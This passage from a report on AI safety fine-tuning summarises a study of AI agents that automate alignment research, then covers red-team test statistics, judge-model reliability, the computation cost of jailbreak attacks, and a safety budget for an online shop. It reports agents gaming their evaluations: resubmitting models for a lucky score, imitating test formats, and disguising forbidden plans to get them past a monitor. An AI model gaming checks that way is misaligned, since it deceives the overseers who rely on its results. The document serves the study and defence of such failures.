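In all of these projects, people invented the training method. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave that job to AI agents as well. They built "automated alignment researchers" from Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to work on ten problems, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and flattering the user. The agents had to improve small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

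Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results from that method. A monitoring model then checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The rules banned training on test data and copying answers from a stronger model.

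The evaluator measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered on several tests:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across tests, which falls below the ordinary average when improvement is uneven. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps, for example, gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

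The best methods closed 67% of the gap for jailbreaks, 79% for prompt injection and 82% for deception, but only 26% for flattery. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

About 74% of the methods used the target model's own outputs as training material. Since the agents could not copy a stronger model, this supports the idea that the target models could already produce much of the desired behaviour. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

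The cost was modest, at about $960 per problem for five agents working for 48 hours, each using about $4 of model time an hour. Across the study, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, training them takes roughly 800 processor-hours, not including the evaluations.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research were paid $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human participants could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts per problem. In a separate experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

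The study also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and could change only the training data. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was directly optimizing for its score on the same automated audit that produced both figures. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

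Here the outside supervision is a set of tests, which the agents sometimes tried to exploit. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated a test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

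The choice of tests matters even without cheating. When agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. An agent also can't work on a failure that no test measures. If the online shop used such an agent to teach a model its courier rule, it would first have to write several different tests of the rule and keep one hidden from the agent.

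## Testing the result and adding up the cost

Whichever method a team uses, it has to decide whether the finished model is safe enough to release. The online shop should run the same tests on the model it downloaded and on its fine-tuned version, because a score for the new model alone doesn't show what fine-tuning changed.

| Test set | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain and disguised | A false courier asks for a customer's address | More harmful answers than before |
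| Harmless but sensitive requests | A customer asks what to do about a stolen password | More refusals than before |
| The task itself | Delivery and refund dialogues held back from training | Lower accuracy, or answers that make no sense |

When fine-tuning makes a model incoherent, a judge model may wrongly label its nonsense as harmful, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity (how unlikely the text is according to another language model) alongside safety. If a model gives only one-word answers, the team could rewrite the safety questions so that they can be answered in one word.

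Using the same requests for both models makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the original model fails on 2 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model fails on 9. If fine-tuning fixed 1 old failure and added 8 new ones, the models differ on 8 + 1 = 9 requests. If fine-tuning had made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and 8 or more of the 9 changes would be new failures only about 2% of the time.

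### How many requests to test

A model that passes every test can still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails on a share p of harmful requests, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
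| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Hossain and colleagues rate the harmfulness of 150 answers from each of two test sets, so finding no failures on one set would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%. In 300 tests, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, from 1.0% with no failures.

How low the bound should be depends on how many harmful requests the model will receive and how bad a failure would be. If the shop expects 500 harmful requests a year, a 1% failure rate means five harmful answers a year, and a 0.1% rate means one every two years. Five a year might be tolerable for rude replies but not for leaked addresses.

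Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Most are big enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass a 520-request test without a failure 59% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 test requests without a failure. Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging their test sets for such rare harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

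Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. That figure assumes separate samples, so a test that gives both models the same requests may need fewer.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request. A standard correction divides the number of tests by:

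1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 300 tests consist of 30 requests in 10 versions each and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 tests count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. The correction is approximate, but because similar tests provide less information, the shop should write 300 different requests rather than reword 30. For the same reason, Kaur counts an expert's hundred attempts as one trial if the expert adapts each attempt to the previous answer.

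### Requests unlike the ones in the test

A bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose the shop's 300 tests are all plainly worded and show a failure rate of at most 1%, but a tenth of the harmful requests it later receives are disguised and the model fails on 20% of those. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Adding more tests with plain wording would not reveal the problem, so the shop should also test disguised requests and report their failure rate separately.

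Public test sets cover a narrow range of what people write to chatbots. Kaur compared two popular sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is weak evidence about attacks because the real messages came from ordinary use, and researchers have no large public collection of real attacks.

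The choice of test set can even determine whether fine-tuning appears to have made a model safer or less safe. Vishnubhotla's team combined 1,840 harmful requests from four public sources. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave fewer harmful answers than the original model to requests from one source and more to requests from another.

### How judges, settings and chance change the score

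Judge models are least reliable on the answers that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and averaging their scores didn't fix the problem. But people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result doesn't show that judges are this unreliable on an ordinary safety test.

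False alarms add up when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that fails 200 times still has an 87% chance of producing at least one apparent success. In one of Schwinn's comparisons, an attack that relied on many attempts seemed the most successful, but it came last once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

The shop can make the same correction by hand. Suppose a judge model flags 30 of 300 answers and staff agree that 12 of them are harmful. The measured failure rate drops from 10% to 4%. Staff should also read a random sample of the 270 answers that the judge passed. If 1 answer in a sample of 100 is harmful, they can expect about 2.7 in all 270, which raises the estimate to 4.9%. Reading the 30 flagged answers and the 100 sampled ones takes a little over four hours at two minutes each.

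A model can also answer the same request differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for one Llama model, the verdict on a single answer differed from the majority verdict on 20 answers for about 7.5% of requests. Using three answers reduced that to 5%. Even the majority verdict can hide rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling eventually draws a harmful answer from many more requests than a single sample does.

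Training itself adds more variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes five training runs with the same data and settings that differed only in the random seed, a number that affects things such as the order of the data. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The shop therefore has to test the exact model it plans to release and test again after every retraining, even if nothing else has changed.

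### How much effort a failure takes

Two models can have the same attack success rate even if one fails at the first attempt and the other at the tenth. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) capture this difference in *Risk Under Pressure* by measuring how much computation an attacker uses. They estimate that running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2 × N × L operations, so a 250-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 trillion. They then add up the computation used in each attempt and record the average total at which attacks have succeeded on half of the harmful requests.

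The table compares three sizes of one Qwen model after up to ten attempts on each of 200 requests. One attack picks from a short list of known ways to disguise a request, and the other searches automatically for text to add to it. Computation is measured in trillions of operations.

| Parameters | Disguises: success | Disguises: computation | Search: success | Search: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
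| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |

Breaking the largest model by search took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest, but with the ready-made disguises it took less than three times as much. An attacker would choose the disguises, so the model's safety depends on the least computation that any successful attack needs.

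This kind of measurement can also reveal uneven safety training. A Qwen model with extra safety training was slightly harder to break by disguising requests than the original version, but automated search succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36% for the original. Breaking the retrained model with disguises took about five times as much computation for harassment, the hardest kind of harm, as for cybercrime, the easiest. A developer could use these differences to decide where to focus the next round of red teaming.

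The absolute numbers are less useful because the published totals look too low to include the judge model, although it is part of the formula. An 8-billion-parameter judge reading 1,800 tokens would need about 29 trillion operations per answer, more than the total reported for breaking the smallest model. All of these attacks were also cheap. The longest runs took about 10 processor-hours for 200 requests, or three minutes each. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is 10 cents per request, too little to deter anyone. Ehghaghi's team also did not test attacks designed for a particular defence, which would probably lower the cost further.

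A failed attack is good evidence of safety only if it would have worked on an unsafe model. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one ninth of what they were, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) is one ninth. If the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the odds fall by only a third. The shop can check its tests by running them on a model with no safety alignment, which should fail most of them.

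### A budget for the online shop

The yearly cost of safety work has three parts:

total = one-off work + (cost of each update × updates per year) + (run-time overhead × inference spending)

The two budgets below assume four updates a year and $12,000 a year for inference, which is what the shop pays to run its assistant. That covers 20,000 conversations a month at 5 cents each. In the conventional pipeline, people write and check the safety examples and read every test answer. In the lighter pipeline, a model writes examples from the shop's policy, a judge model does most of the checking, and the shop applies a one-example repair if refusals weaken.

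| Cost | Conventional | Lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | 20 hours: $1,800 | 20 hours: $1,800 |
| Safety examples | 800 by people: $19,200 | By a model, people check 100: $400 |
| Reading dialogues flagged by a filter | 4 hours: $360 | 4 hours: $360 |
| Writing 600 test requests | 20 hours: $1,800 | 20 hours: $1,800 |
| Setting up the software | 20 hours: $1,800 | 40 hours: $3,600 |
| **One-off work** | **$24,960** | **$7,960** |
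| Red teaming | 40 hours: $3,600 | 8 hours: $720 |
| Examples of new failures | 50 by people: $1,200 | By a model |
| Reading test answers | 600: $1,800 | 130: $390 |
| Computation and model fees | $20 | $40 |
| **Each update** | **$6,620** | **$1,150** |
| **Four updates** | **$26,480** | **$4,600** |
| **Run-time filter** | **24% of $12,000: $2,880** | **5% of $12,000: $600** |
| **First-year total** | **$54,320** | **$13,160** |

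Every quantity here is an assumption except the hourly rate of $90, which is the median that AITraining.jobs gives for advertised red-teaming and safety work, and the 24% overhead, which is close to Anthropic's figure for its first generation of classifiers. The budget assumes 10 minutes to write an example, two minutes to write a test request, and two minutes to check an example or read an answer, with three checks per example. The assumed 5% overhead is higher than the 1% that Anthropic reports for its newest filter, because a separate classifier adds proportionally more computation to a model as small as the shop's.

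From the second year, the totals fall to $29,360 for the conventional pipeline and $5,200 for the lighter one. Nearly half of the first-year saving comes from having a model write the initial examples. Another $11,520 comes from doing less red teaming, which reduces safety work rather than making it more efficient. If the lighter pipeline kept 40 hours of red teaming per update, it would cost $24,680 in the first year, still less than half the cost of the conventional one.

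Neither budget includes the cost of mistaken refusals, which can be more than the cost of the filter. If the assistant wrongly refuses one more conversation in every hundred, staff have to handle 200 more a month. At five minutes each and an assumed $20 an hour, that adds $4,000 a year.

### Which input matters most

This table shows how much the first-year total rises when one input doubles and the others stay the same.

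| Input doubled | Conventional | Lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +$51,360 | +$12,300 |
| Updates per year | +$26,480 | +$4,600 |
| Initial safety examples | +$19,200 | +$400 |
| Red-team hours per update | +$14,400 | +$2,880 |
| Inference spending | +$2,880 | +$600 |

Hourly pay has the largest effect on the cost of both pipelines because nearly all the money goes to people. At $50 or $150 an hour, the lowest and highest platform medians for this work, the conventional pipeline would cost about $31,500 or $88,600.

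The number of updates could vary much more than pay. A company that retrained its assistant every week would spend about $372,000 a year with the conventional pipeline, or $68,000 with the lighter one. Saving small changes for a quarterly release is therefore one of the easiest ways to cut the cost, provided that a run-time filter or a simple rule can handle urgent problems in the meantime.

A stricter safety target is expensive too. To lower the upper bound on harmful requests from 1% to 0.1%, the shop would have to write 2,700 more test requests, at a cost of $8,100. In the conventional pipeline, it would also have to read 2,700 more answers after each update, at $8,100 each time. The first-year total would rise from $54,320 to $94,820. A judge model could read most of those answers for very little money, but its mistakes would limit how far the shop could trust the tighter bound.

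### Companies with more users

Writing a policy, building a test set and setting up the software are fixed costs. The costs of red teaming, repairs and retesting recur with every update, however many people use the model. The costs of run-time filtering and handling mistaken refusals grow with use.

Fixed and recurring costs are hardest on small teams. At the shop's 240,000 conversations a year, the conventional pipeline costs about 23 cents per conversation, more than four times the cost of running the assistant, while the lighter pipeline costs 5 to 6 cents. With a hundred times as many conversations and the same policy and tests, the conventional pipeline would cost less than 2 cents per conversation, most of it for the filter. A small team therefore gains most by reusing fixed-cost work that others have already done, such as public test sets, open guard models and the original developer's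 alignment training.

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can build its tests once, but it has to run them on every customer's model. If it handled 1,000 models a year and staff read 130 answers from each, the reading alone would take about 4,300 hours and cost $390,000. The company will probably use a judge model for most of this work and have staff read only the disputed cases.

Testing at this scale also lets some bad models through. A model that fails on 1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If 100 of the 1,000 models were that bad, about 5 of them would pass. GradShield, the filtering method from Hu and colleagues, depends on the same kind of test. If repeated filtering can't produce a model that is both safe and useful, the provider rejects the customer's request. The provider then pays for the computation or passes the cost on to its customers,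 including those whose data caused no trouble.

For a frontier developer, the costs that grow with use matter most. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. That figure includes training and research. If half of it went to running models, a filter with a 1% overhead on all traffic would cost $200 million a year, and one with the first generation's 23.7% overhead would cost $4.7 billion. Cutting the overhead by one percentage point would save the shop only $120 a year, but it would save the developer many times the cost of the research team that did it.

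### What cheaper AI changes

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The cost falls 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, slowing to 32% a quarter after two years. Labelling ordinary safety examples probably needs an older level of performance, so its price may fall more slowly than the average.

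Other ways of measuring give much smaller declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of AI services fell by about 52% a year after adjusting for quality, but by only 10% for the same model. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, while Zhu tracked prices across the market. A buyer who keeps using the same model, or moves to one that reasons for longer, may see little of the 13-fold decline.

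For the shop, even a 13-fold drop would make little difference by itself. Computation, model fees and the run-time filter make up $860 of the lighter pipeline's $13,160, so making them free would save less than 7%. Switching to a cheaper judge model could cost the shop money, because staff would have to compare the new judge with their own labels. Reading 130 answers to do so costs $390, more than the shop spends on computation and model fees in a year. A company that judges millions of answers would recover that expense almost immediately.

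Cheaper AI saves much more when it replaces hours of human work. In the conventional pipeline, writing and checking examples costs $24,000 in the first year and red teaming costs $14,400. Models can already do most of the writing and checking and part of the red teaming. They are less able to replace the people who write the policy, settle disputed cases and check the judge, because the purpose of these jobs is to find out what people want the model to do. That work takes about as long even as models get cheaper, so it will make up a growing share of the cost.

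Attackers also benefit from lower prices. An attack that costs 10 cents today will cost less next year, so a defender who measures safety by how much an attacker must spend will have to measure it again. Red teaming may therefore take up more of a developer's budget even as each automated attempt gets cheaper.
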